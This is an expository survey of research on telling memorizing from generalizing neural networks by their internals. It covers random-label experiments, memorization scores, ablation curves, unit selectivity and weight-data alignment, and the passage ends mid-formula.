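# Internal Signs of Memorization and Generalization in Neural Networks

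## What is a memorizing network, and what would count as a sign of one from the inside?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it. It learns to do this from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It memorizes an example when it gives the right answer only because that example was in its training data. It generalizes when it has learned patterns that also give right answers for new inputs. Most networks do some of both, and their scores on the training data do not show how much of each. Since about 2017, researchers have therefore looked for the difference inside the networks, in the numbers that make them up.

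### How a network computes and learns

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function, usually one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. In a convolutional network, a common kind for images, the same small set of weights slides across the image, and "unit" means one whole channel, or feature map, of the resulting activations. The last layer has one unit per possible label, and the network's output is the label whose unit has the highest value.

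Each setting of a network's weights determines a classifier, a function from inputs to labels, and learning consists in finding a good setting (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). Gradient descent looks for one by repeatedly computing the training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the given labels, and changing each weight slightly in the direction that would lower it. One pass through the training data is an epoch. Training accuracy is the share of training examples the network gets right, test accuracy is the same share on examples kept out of training, and the generalization gap is the difference between them.

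### The random-label experiment

The founding experiment comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). Zhang and colleagues replaced all 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with random ones, so one frog might be labeled a truck and the next a ship. They did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Nothing in a picture predicts its random label, so a network can fit these labels only by memorizing them. They kept the architecture, size and training settings the same. The table shows their results without regularizers, which are commonly added to training to discourage overfitting.

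| Network and dataset | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional), CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional), CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three layers of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| | random | 100% | 10.48% |
| Inception V3 (convolutional), ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
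| | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so the networks trained on random labels learned nothing that helped them classify new images. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks even fitted images of pure noise. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights is large enough to reproduce any labeling of *n* inputs that consist of *d* numbers each.

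The two small Inception networks in the table have the same arrangement of 1,649,402 weights, and both fit their training sets perfectly. The network trained on true labels classifies most new photographs correctly, while the other is right only by chance. Since their training figures agree, the difference must lie in the values of the weights and the activations they produce. However, the true-label network got every training image right but about one new image in seven wrong. It probably got some training images right only because it had seen them, so it isn't a pure case of generalization.

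The result was a problem for classical learning theory, which guarantees a small generalization gap when a method chooses from a limited class of functions. The theory gives no useful guarantee for a class rich enough to fit random labels. Newer explanations rely on some property of the individual trained network, such as small weights, but Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects these properties to generalization. An internal sign of memorization is also a property of one trained network, and no theorem connects it to what the network has memorized, so only experiments can establish the connection.

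### Three cases

Experiments on memorization use three different situations, and a finding from one need not hold in another.

A network trained only on random labels has memorized every training example it gets right. It has to be compared with a second network trained on true labels, and the two may differ in many ways besides memorization.

Label noise is a milder change, in which the experimenter replaces a stated fraction of the labels with wrong or random ones and leaves the rest true. The same network then both memorizes and generalizes, so researchers can compare its correctly labeled examples with its wrongly labeled ones. Zhang and colleagues varied the fraction from none to all on CIFAR-10. The network fitted the training labels perfectly every time, but as the fraction grew, its error on the test images rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

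How the experimenter draws the labels affects what the network can learn from them. With ten classes, a label drawn at random from all ten is correct one time in ten. If every label must be wrong, the labels are no longer random, because a thousand pictures of a 3 with every label except "3" carry information about what a 3 looks like. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a small network both ways on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Test accuracy was 10.1% with random labels, which is chance, and 0.5% with all-wrong labels, because the network had learned which answer to avoid.

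The remaining case is a single memorized example inside a network that otherwise generalizes. The example may be correctly labeled but unusual, such as a photo of a bobsled from an angle no other training image shares, so the network would not have learned its label from the rest of the data. This case is the closest to what happens in ordinary training and the hardest to establish.

### Scoring a single example

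Feldman gave the informal idea in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019): a learning method has memorized an example's label if the trained model predicts that label, but would be unlikely to do so had the example been missing from the training set. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, turned this into measurements. For a training method *A*, a training set *S* and its *i*-th example, with input *x*ᵢ and label *y*ᵢ, the leave-one-out memorization score is

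mem(*A*, *S*, *i*) = Pr[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ, with *h* trained on *S*] − Pr[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ, with *h* trained on *S* without example *i*].

The probabilities are taken over random factors in training, such as the starting weights. Suppose that 98 of 100 networks trained with a certain image classify it correctly, but only 10 of 100 trained without it do. The score is 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88, and the image counts as largely memorized. For an ordinary picture of a cat, the probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.97. The score would then be only 0.02, because networks can learn to classify the picture correctly from other pictures of cats.

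Applying the definition directly would require retraining a separate set of networks for every example. Feldman and Zhang estimate that this would take millions of training runs for 50,000 examples and a standard deviation below 0.1. Instead, they trained each network on a random 70% of the data. Any given example is then present for some networks and absent for others, so the same collection of networks can be used for every example. They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph collection with 100 classes, and 2,000 for ImageNet.

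Images with low scores were typical, while those with high scores were a mix of atypical, ambiguous and mislabeled ones. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random examples, so memorizing them had helped the networks classify new images. A network can therefore generalize well partly because it memorizes in this sense. The scores also agreed well across four architectures.

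Later work has mostly confirmed that the shortcut works. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) compared it with the true leave-one-out score on 150 images from CIFAR-100 and found close agreement, although the comparison was rough because it used only one retrained network per omitted image. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) still treats the exact score as impractical to compute and uses an example's average loss over training instead.

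Most experiments on the inside of networks plant mislabeled examples in the training data. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) points out that a network must memorize these examples to predict their assigned labels, so the experimenter knows in advance which examples are memorized and doesn't need to retrain the network to find them. However, the rest of the data pulls the network away from a false label, and it may not do the same for an unusual picture with a correct label. Findings about planted errors may therefore not hold for naturally atypical examples. Maini and colleagues studied both.

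In their survey *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that definitions of "memorization" are inconsistent and sometimes contradictory, and that many papers use the word for any fitting of the training data.

### Which comes first

When some training labels are wrong, networks usually fit the correct ones first. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then fell as they fitted the wrong labels. Over the same period, the networks' decision boundaries became more intricate, so that for a growing share of images an imperceptibly small change in the pixels could change the answer. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn simple patterns before they memorize.

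Baygorrea and Gomes saw the same two phases in 2026 and timed them more precisely. With 20% of the MNIST labels wrong, their network at epoch 5 predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabeled images. It began memorizing the wrong labels around epoch 11 and had memorized half of them by epoch 18. Test accuracy dropped from a peak of 97.3% to 85.5% by the end of training. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports the same order in language models trained on sums, some of which had wrong answers.

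This order does not always hold, however. In grokking, which *ILDR* (2026) describes, a network reaches near-perfect training accuracy while still doing badly on new data, and begins to generalize only much later and rather suddenly. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found this on arithmetic tasks with label noise, where the networks fitted the noisy labels faster than the clean ones. Late learning is therefore not a reliable sign of memorization.

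### Reading a layer

Two tools recur in the search for signs. One is covariance, which measures how the activations of two units in a layer vary together. Each image can be plotted as a dot, with one unit's activation on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. If the two units tend to be high for the same images, the dots form a tilted oval. To calculate the covariance, we multiply the first unit's difference from its average by the second unit's difference from its own average for each image, then take the mean of these products over all images.

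The principal components are the axes of the oval, the long one first and the short one at right angles to it. If each unit has a variance (its covariance with itself) of 5 and the covariance between them is 4, the dots have a variance of 9 along the rising diagonal and 1 across it. The rising diagonal, which weights the two units equally, therefore accounts for 90% of the variation. A layer of 512 units has 512 such axes, calculated in the same way. The method also works for the pixels of the input images and for a layer's weights, so we can check whether the weights and data share their principal axes.

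The other tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained on one layer's activations for many images to predict something about each image, such as the true class of a mislabeled one. The trained network itself is left unchanged. If the probe succeeds on images it was not fitted to, the information is present in that layer, but the network may not use it, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) stresses. The same paper shows that a probe for positive and negative sentiment had some success on a language model with random weights. A probe's accuracy therefore means little without a comparison to the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

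### Tests for a sign

A proposed sign has to separate memorizing from generalizing networks when both have the same training loss. Otherwise it may measure only how far training has progressed. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) therefore trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks to the same loss threshold, then checked how well some 40 measures ranked them by generalization gap.

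Two networks trained to the same loss, one on true labels and one on random labels, can still differ in ways unrelated to memorization. According to *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021), a network with random labels takes longer to fit its data and can reach a low loss only by increasing the overall size of its weights. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) likewise found that four measures of weight size were all higher after training on random labels. Any measure that grows with weight size or training time will therefore differ between the two networks, whether or not it has to do with memorization. Among the networks of Jiang and colleagues, all trained on true labels, many measures based on weight size ranked generalization in the wrong order. To control for these side effects, an experimenter can rescale the weights before comparing the networks, or change the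 training schedule. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on three architectures with a constant learning rate (the size of the steps in gradient descent), because the shrinking steps in the original experiment were a possible confound.

A sign of memorization should also hold across architectures. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) found that sharpness, the amount the loss rises when the weights change slightly, did not. In larger networks it was higher after training on random labels than on true ones, as expected, but in smaller networks it was lower.

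A sign that passes all of this is still a correlation. Jiang and colleagues point out that a training setting such as batch size may change both the measure and the generalization gap, with no causal link between the two. They also warn that sets of networks trained with different proportions of random labels are artificial, and that conclusions from them may not apply to ordinary training.

Intervention gives stronger evidence. If certain units are unusually active on memorized images, an experimenter can set their activations to zero, which is called ablation, and see which images the network then gets wrong. If it fails on the memorized images but not the others, and ablating the same number of randomly chosen units does not have this effect, then the chosen units help produce the memorized answers. An ablation that does no harm is harder to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*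 notes that networks often contain several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behavior, and that when an experimenter removes one, another can take over. The ablated units may therefore play no part in the memory, or other units may have taken over their role.

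## Do memorizing networks depend more on individual units?

If a network stores its answers one by one, damage in random places should destroy some of them. A network that has learned a general rule may keep working after the same damage, because many units can support one rule. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on three image datasets in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. They claim that memorizing networks rely more on single directions than generalizing networks do, where a direction is either one unit's activation or a weighted combination of several units' activations.

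The argument is based on description length, the amount of information needed to write something down. A rule such as "cats have pointed ears" is short, while a list of arbitrary labels needs an entry for every picture. A memorizing network should therefore use more of its capacity and more directions, so a random disturbance is more likely to affect something it uses. This assumes that the memorized labels take up a sizeable part of the network. If they fit into ten units out of ten thousand, removing one unit at random would rarely affect them.

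### Removing units one after another

Suppose two networks have ten units each, and both correctly label the same ten training pictures as cats or dogs. In the first network, each unit is active for a different picture and provides the label for it. In the second, all ten units respond to the same feature, such as the shape of the ears, and the output follows the majority. If we set three units to zero, the first network gets only seven pictures right, counting a picture without an answer as wrong. The second still gets all ten right because the other seven units give the same answer as before. As we remove more units, the first network loses one picture each time, while the second keeps its full score until the last unit is gone.

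A cumulative ablation curve plots accuracy against the number of units removed. The area under the curve, as a fraction of the largest possible area, summarizes it in one number. In the toy case, this number is 0.5 for the network that stores answers and 0.95 for the one that votes.

Morcos and colleagues drew such curves for a fully connected network on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer convolutional network (ResNet-50) on ImageNet. To force the networks to memorize, they shuffled a fraction of the labels among the training images, which keeps the number of images per label the same but breaks the link between image and label. They then set units to zero in ten different random orders. Because a network cannot generalize from shuffled labels, they measured accuracy on the training images. Every curve starts near 100%, since all the networks had fitted these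 images almost perfectly, and ends at chance.

On all three datasets, accuracy fell faster in networks trained on corrupted labels than in networks trained on true ones, but a larger fraction of corrupted labels did not always produce a faster drop. A faster drop therefore suggests that a network has memorized something, but does not reliably indicate how much.

The experimenters removed units from every layer of the MNIST network but only from the last three layers of the two larger, convolutional networks, so the result for those two applies only to late layers. In a separate test on networks trained with true labels, removing units from early layers did more damage than removing them from late ones, so the comparison left out the layers where removing units does the most damage.

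The method passes one of the previous section's controls, the one for weight size. If we multiply a unit's activation by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network still computes the same function, and setting that unit to zero has the same effect. Such a difference in scale therefore cannot produce a steeper ablation curve.

Setting units to zero tests only directions that coincide with single units. To test others, Morcos and colleagues added random noise to all units at once, scaled to how much each unit normally varies. As they gradually increased the noise, the networks trained on corrupted labels again lost accuracy sooner, this time consistently on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their fragility therefore extends beyond the directions of single units. But noise in every unit disturbs the whole layer, so this test shows that these networks tolerate less disturbance in general,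 not that any one direction carries a particular memory.

### Dropout and batch normalization

Dropout is a training method that switches off a random share of the units at every step, much like ablation. Morcos and colleagues argued that it would remove the difference between memorizing and generalizing networks only up to a point, because a network can protect a memory by copying it to several units, and nothing in training favors more copies than dropout requires.

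Suppose, for example, that a network stores each memorized answer in three units, any one of which can produce it. If we remove 30% of the units at random, the network loses an answer only if all three of that answer's units are removed. The probability of this is about 0.3³, or 2.7%, so the network is hardly affected. If we remove 80%, the probability rises to about 0.8³, or 51%, and the network loses about half its memorized answers. A rule supported by a hundred units would still have about twenty of them.

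The experimental results were consistent with this. Morcos and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, some on true labels and some on random ones. Both kinds lost little accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in the random-label networks, while the true-label networks had similar curves at all three dropout rates. Dropout did make memorizing harder, as the random-label networks needed more epochs and fitted their labels less well at higher rates. But for a network trained with dropout, the part of the ablation curve below the dropout rate gives almost no information about memorization.

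Batch normalization had a broader effect. It shifts and rescales each unit's activations during training so that they have a standard mean and spread within each batch of examples. CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalization withstood ablation consistently better than networks without it, although both kinds were trained on true labels. Design choices alone can thus give two networks quite different ablation curves, so a comparison between memorizing and generalizing networks has to keep them fixed.

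### Can the curve predict generalization?

Morcos and colleagues also tested whether the ablation curve separates better from worse networks in ordinary training. They trained 200 networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with true labels, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five networks that generalized best withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst. Across all 200, the areas under the curves formed separate clusters instead of varying gradually, possibly because training had found only a few kinds of solution. Within clusters, networks with smaller areas also tended to have larger generalization errors.

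If this relationship is reliable, it could be used to choose between networks without setting aside any test data. Morcos and colleagues tested it on 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of training settings. The area under the ablation curve and test accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.914. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They then repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 combinations and picked the one with the largest area. The pick had the best test accuracy of the 48 in 13% of draws, was among the best five in 83% and was among the best ten in 98%. For random picks, these figures would be about 2%, 10% and 21%. On average, the chosen network's test accuracy was about one percentage point below the best available.

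They also followed the area during training. In an MNIST network, it began to shrink when training loss and test loss separated, which is when one would want to stop training. Area and test loss had a correlation of −0.728, but it is unclear whether this number is for the MNIST network, as stated in the paper's text, or for a CIFAR-10 network, as stated in the figure caption.

The 0.914 has a weakness, because the networks all trained for 100 epochs instead of to a common loss. Jiang and colleagues found that the training loss alone can predict generalization very well in that situation, so the ablation curve may have picked up the same difference. The curve can evidently also change while generalization stays much the same. *AL2* (2020), which adds a penalty on activations during training, reports a stage of training at which a network with the penalty and one without it performed about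 equally well, yet the area under the ablation curve was larger with the penalty.

The obvious remedy would be to include ablation curves in the large comparisons of generalization measures, but neither of the two best-known comparisons seems to include them. Jiang and colleagues describe families of measures based on parameter counts, weight norms, margins (how far the correct label's score is above the highest other score), sharpness and the course of training. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) tested 24 measures derived from that list and grouped them under similar headings.

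Their results are still a reason for caution about relying on a high average correlation. Dziugaite and colleagues trained 10,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, with 1,000 combinations of settings and ten runs of each. They compared networks that differed in only one setting and checked whether each measure correctly predicted which would generalize better. Each of the 24 measures, including those that did well on average, was wrong in every run of at least one comparison. *Position* (2025) likewise argues that many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile. A correlation from one architecture on one dataset, such as the 0.914, doesn't rule out such failures.

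Random pruning is the measure closest to ablation that appears in a broad comparison. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) tests it on 324 networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting individual weights to zero instead of whole units. The test finds the smallest fraction of weights that a network can keep without its training loss rising by more than 10%. The weights are removed either at random or starting with the smallest. The table shows Kendall's correlation with generalization, which is the share of pairs of networks that a measure orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. The first column of numbers covers all networks together, and the others cover networks that differ only in the setting named.

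| Measure | All networks | Dropout rate | Depth | Width | Data augmentation | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing random weights | 0.584 | 0.626 | 0.259 | 0.071 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
| Removing the smallest weights | 0.650 | 0.699 | 0.225 | 0.158 | 0.012 | −0.001 |
| Adding noise to the weights | 0.425 | 0.515 | 0.183 | 0.116 | 0.096 | 0.076 |
| Normalized margins | 0.806 | 0.833 | 0.579 | 0.067 | 0.112 | 0.080 |

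A value of 0.584 means that random pruning put about 79% of the pairs in the right order. However, much of this success seems to come from the dropout rate. Dropout makes networks tolerate missing parts and often improves generalization, so it may account for both. When only the width, the data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) changed, the correlation was close to zero. Kuhn and colleagues considered a direct causal link between pruning and generalization somewhat unlikely. The same doubt applies to ablating units.

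In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS held a competition to predict how well a network generalizes, given the trained network and its training data. All the networks had fitted their training sets almost perfectly. *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2020) describes the fifth-place entry, a similar noise test that added noise to the activations of each layer and measured how much of it reached the next. The competition scored each measure by how much it added to what the training settings already predicted. The entry's best measure scored 7.76, 8.02, 0.67 and 9.58 on the four final tasks, and was among the weaker measures on several of the earlier tasks. Resistance to noise predicts generalization for some groups of networks and hardly at all for others.

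Other entrants predicted generalization better by using more natural disturbances. Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, won the competition by combining a measure of how tightly each class's activations cluster with a measure of how well the network classifies blends of two training images from the same class. They expected blends to expose random labels too, because the network is likely to misclassify a blend if one of its two images has a wrong label. Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, then varied the strength of the blend and summarized the whole curve of accuracy against strength, much as the area summarizes an ablation curve. This beat the winning entry on most of the competition's eight tasks. They also tried random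 noise, but blending predicted generalization better.

### Units that respond to one class

If damage to random units hurts memorizing networks more, one might suspect that highly specialized units are a bad sign. Morcos and colleagues measured specialization with a selectivity index,

selectivity = (*μ*max − *μ*rest) / (*μ*max + *μ*rest),

where *μ*max is the unit's mean activation for the class that excites it most and *μ*rest is its mean activation for all other classes. A unit with a mean of 9 for waterfalls and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. A unit that responds equally to all classes has a selectivity of 0.

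Morcos and colleagues then removed units one at a time from networks trained on true labels and recorded the change in test loss. A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance, measured by this change. The correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, but nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. On ImageNet, too, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing others. Batch normalization, which makes networks more robust to ablation, also lowered the selectivity of their channels. They suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that looking for such units could mislead researchers who study networks this way.

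Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that the answer depends on what one counts as damage. They removed single units from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responded to beds from a Places network lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. With 365 classes of equal size, a 50-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points, so such a loss is almost always too small to notice in an average over all classes.

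A unit's selectivity did predict the damage to the class that its removal harmed most. Zhou and colleagues also removed groups of units. When they removed the five units that mattered most for a class, accuracy on that class fell by 28 points on average, and when they removed the top ten, it fell by more than 40. Removing five or ten random units changed almost nothing. To test whether removing any direction would have the same effect, they rotated the axes of a layer at random, so that each new axis mixed many units, and removed one axis at a time. This damaged particular classes less than removing real units did. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a similar pattern, with some units important for most classes, some for a few and some for none.

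These networks had learned from true labels, and Zhou and colleagues measured the damage on images held out of training. Recognizing a bed helps a network identify bedrooms it has not seen. A network can therefore generalize even when some of its answers depend heavily on one unit, so this dependence is not by itself a sign of memorization.

The same experiments show that spreading information over more units does not always help a network generalize. Batch normalization reduced the class-specific damage from removing single units, but the network generalized about as well as before. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to whole channels in the fifth convolutional layer, removing any one channel there did much less damage to individual classes, but accuracy on held-out images was 2% lower. Units in the layer below compensated by becoming more specialized.

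### Which directions matter

The ablations described so far set a unit to zero, but fixing a unit at its average activation also removes the information it carries. Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 and found that fixing channels at their mean did clearly more damage. This may be because zero is the more typical value for many units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Measured reliance on individual units therefore depends on the replacement value. Morcos and colleagues used only zero in their comparisons between true and corrupted labels.

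The choice of direction matters even more. In *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018) asked how far they could simplify a layer's activations before the network made mistakes. They took a batch of images from one class and arranged the activations in a matrix with a column for each unit and a row for each image (in convolutional layers, for each position in each image). They then approximated each row as a weighted sum of a small number *k* of activation patterns. Non-negative matrix factorization allows no negative numbers in the patterns or the weights. Principal component analysis (PCA), which uses the principal components from the previous section, allows them in both. They put the simplified activations back into the network and measured its accuracy for increasing values of *k*.

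A network should need only a few patterns if it has learned what the images of a class have in common, and more if it has learned the images one by one. In the last three convolutional layers of CIFAR-10 networks, Collins and colleagues found that networks trained with more label noise needed more patterns. They found similar behavior on pictures of clothes and house numbers and on recordings of city sounds. They also repeated the random ablation of units and confirmed that it separates the levels of label noise, although less clearly than non-negative factorization does.

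In a layer-by-layer comparison, networks trained with partial label noise behaved like those trained on clean labels in the early layers and differed only in later ones. Networks trained on entirely random labels already differed in earlier layers. This is a reason not to treat training on fully random labels as just the extreme case of label noise.

The factorization also tracked generalization in networks trained on true labels. For each of 96 CIFAR-10 networks, Collins and colleagues computed the area under the curve of accuracy against *k*, or against the number of units for random ablation. The Pearson correlation between this area and the generalization error, which measures how close their relationship is to a straight line, was −0.82 for non-negative factorization and −0.61 for random ablation. The paper prints −.064 for PCA but ranks it between the other two, so the intended figure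 is probably −0.64. In three training runs, the area for non-negative factorization peaked almost exactly when the test loss was lowest.

Collins and colleagues then reversed the procedure, subtracting the main patterns from the activations and passing on only what was left. This time, the networks without forced memorization were harmed most. The heading of the figure caption gives the opposite result, but the caption's last sentence agrees with the text. The text's version also fits their test on VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet that is known to generalize well. Removing the main patterns from its activations sharply reduced accuracy, especially for batches of a single class.

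The toy networks show why both results can be true. In the voting network, all ten units rise and fall together from picture to picture, so all the information the network uses lies along one direction, the equally weighted sum of the units. Removing three units leaves that information in the other seven, but removing the shared direction destroys every answer. In the network that stores answers, each unit varies on its own and the information is spread evenly across directions, so removing one direction loses only about one answer. *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity* (2021) uses a similar idea. It removes the units most active for a class and predicts that the better-generalizing network will lose accuracy sooner.

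The claim that memorizing networks rely more on single directions therefore holds for directions chosen at random, including single units removed in random order. But the evidence suggests that memorizing networks rely less on the few directions that carry most of the activity. "Robustness to random damage" would be a more accurate name for what the cumulative ablation curve measures. This robustness is also related to flat minima, which are solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

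Memories spread over several units can produce an even steeper curve than memories stored in single units, as long as each of those units is indispensable. Suppose every memorized answer needs five units. Removing 10% of the units at random then destroys an answer with a probability of about 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, compared with 10% if the answer needed only one unit. Morcos and colleagues also measured accuracy over the whole training set, so in their networks with label noise we cannot tell whether the mislabeled images failed first or the correctly labeled ones failed along with them. Locating a memory requires taking a single example and counting how many neurons it takes to change the network's prediction for it, as Maini and colleagues did in 2023.

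## What do a network's weights learn when the labels are random?

Images contain patterns that a network can learn even when the labels are random. In a photograph, for example, neighboring pixels usually have similar colors. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved that, under certain conditions, the first-layer weights of a network trained only on random labels vary along the same principal axes as the input data. They also found that this alignment can help the network learn a second task faster.

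### Why the weights follow the data

A first-layer unit has one weight for each number in its input, so we can plot its weights as a point in the same space as the inputs. The units of many trained networks form a cloud in this space, and this cloud has principal axes, just as the cloud of inputs does. The weights are aligned with the data if the two clouds have the same principal axes.

The proof assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero, that the initial weights are isotropic (equally likely to point in any direction), and that the labels are random and independent of the inputs. For a convolutional layer, it also assumes that the image patches its filters cover are independent of one another and do not overlap. Under these assumptions, the first-layer weights have mean zero and a covariance aligned with that of the data after any number of training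 steps. This covariance is an average over all random draws of the data, labels and starting weights, so the weights of a single network match it only approximately.

The proof uses symmetry, and two dimensions are enough to show how it works. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that vary independently and by different amounts. The coordinate axes are then the principal axes of the data, so we need to show that a unit's two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, have zero covariance.

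Suppose two training runs use the same labels, but the second flips the sign of *x*₁ in every input and of *w*₁ in every unit's starting weights. A first-layer unit depends on its input only through *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, which stays the same when both signs flip, so the activations, outputs and loss are the same in both runs. The gradient for *w*₁ is a sum of multiples of *x*₁, so it has the opposite sign in the second run, and each unit's *w*₁ continues to differ only in sign between the runs after every step. A unit that ends the first run with the weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) therefore ends the second with (−*w*₁, *w*₂).

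The second run was just as likely as the first, because the Gaussian inputs and the isotropic initial weights are symmetric and the labels don't depend on the inputs. The final weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) and (−*w*₁, *w*₂) are therefore equally likely. Their products, *w*₁*w*₂ and −*w*₁*w*₂, cancel in the average, so the covariance is zero. With more dimensions, the same argument applies to each pair of axes.

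The proof works for any number of later layers, any number of classes and any learning rate, but the training method must treat all directions alike. This condition allows a penalty on the squares of the weights but rules out one on their absolute values. Maennel and colleagues also list Adam, a variant of gradient descent, among the permitted methods. This appears to be a mistake, because Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

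### True labels and small patches

With true labels, flipping the sign of *x*₁ changes the task. Suppose the label is "cat" when *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 0 and "dog" otherwise. If we flip *x*₁ and keep the labels, the rule for "cat" becomes −*x*₁ + *x*₂ > 0. The two runs are no longer equally likely, because only one has data that follow the original rule. A network that learns the original rule will tend to have units whose two weights share the same sign, so the covariance between the two weights is positive and the axes of the weights tilt away from those of the data.

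In image networks, however, a first-layer filter often covers only 3 × 3 pixels, and a patch that small reveals almost nothing about the label. A green patch may come from a frog or from the grass under a horse. For a single filter, even true labels are therefore almost random. Maennel and colleagues trained a small network with 256 such filters on CIFAR-10, once with true labels and once with random ones, and the filters stayed closely aligned with the image patches both times.

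Alignment therefore can't serve as a sign of memorization, because it also appears in networks that generalize. The same reasoning suggests that it would appear when only some labels are random, but Maennel and colleagues tested only true or wholly random labels. A different kind of alignment, between a network's inner layers, does distinguish memorization from generalization. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* found that it persists with true labels but disappears with random ones.

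The alignment is also hard to see. When Maennel and colleagues trained 70 larger networks on random labels, individual first-layer filters did not visibly resemble the principal axes of the patches. The resemblance appeared only when they pooled the filters from all the networks and computed their principal axes.

### The misalignment score

The angles between corresponding axes can be an unreliable measure of alignment, because if a cloud is almost equally wide in two directions, a slightly different sample can turn its axes a long way. Maennel and colleagues saw this when they compared the weights of two groups of 30 networks trained in the same way. The cosine of the angle between the groups' first axes was 0.97 (identical directions give 1), but only 0.60 for the eleventh axes.

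They therefore asked how far the weight covariance is from the nearest covariance that is aligned with the data. For a data covariance *A* and a weight covariance *B* in *d* dimensions, the misalignment score is

*M*(*A*, *B*) = min over all *Σ* aligned with *A* of ½ tr(*Σ*⁻¹*B* + *B*⁻¹*Σ*) − *d*,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The quantity to be minimized measures how easily one could tell samples from two Gaussian distributions apart, one with covariance *B* and the other with covariance *Σ*. Directions that are hard to determine therefore have little effect on the score. If the data have a different variance along each of their axes *v*₁, …, *v*_d, the minimum is

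*M*(*A*, *B*) = Σᵢ [√((*v*ᵢᵀ*B**v*ᵢ)(*v*ᵢᵀ*B*⁻¹*v*ᵢ)) − 1].

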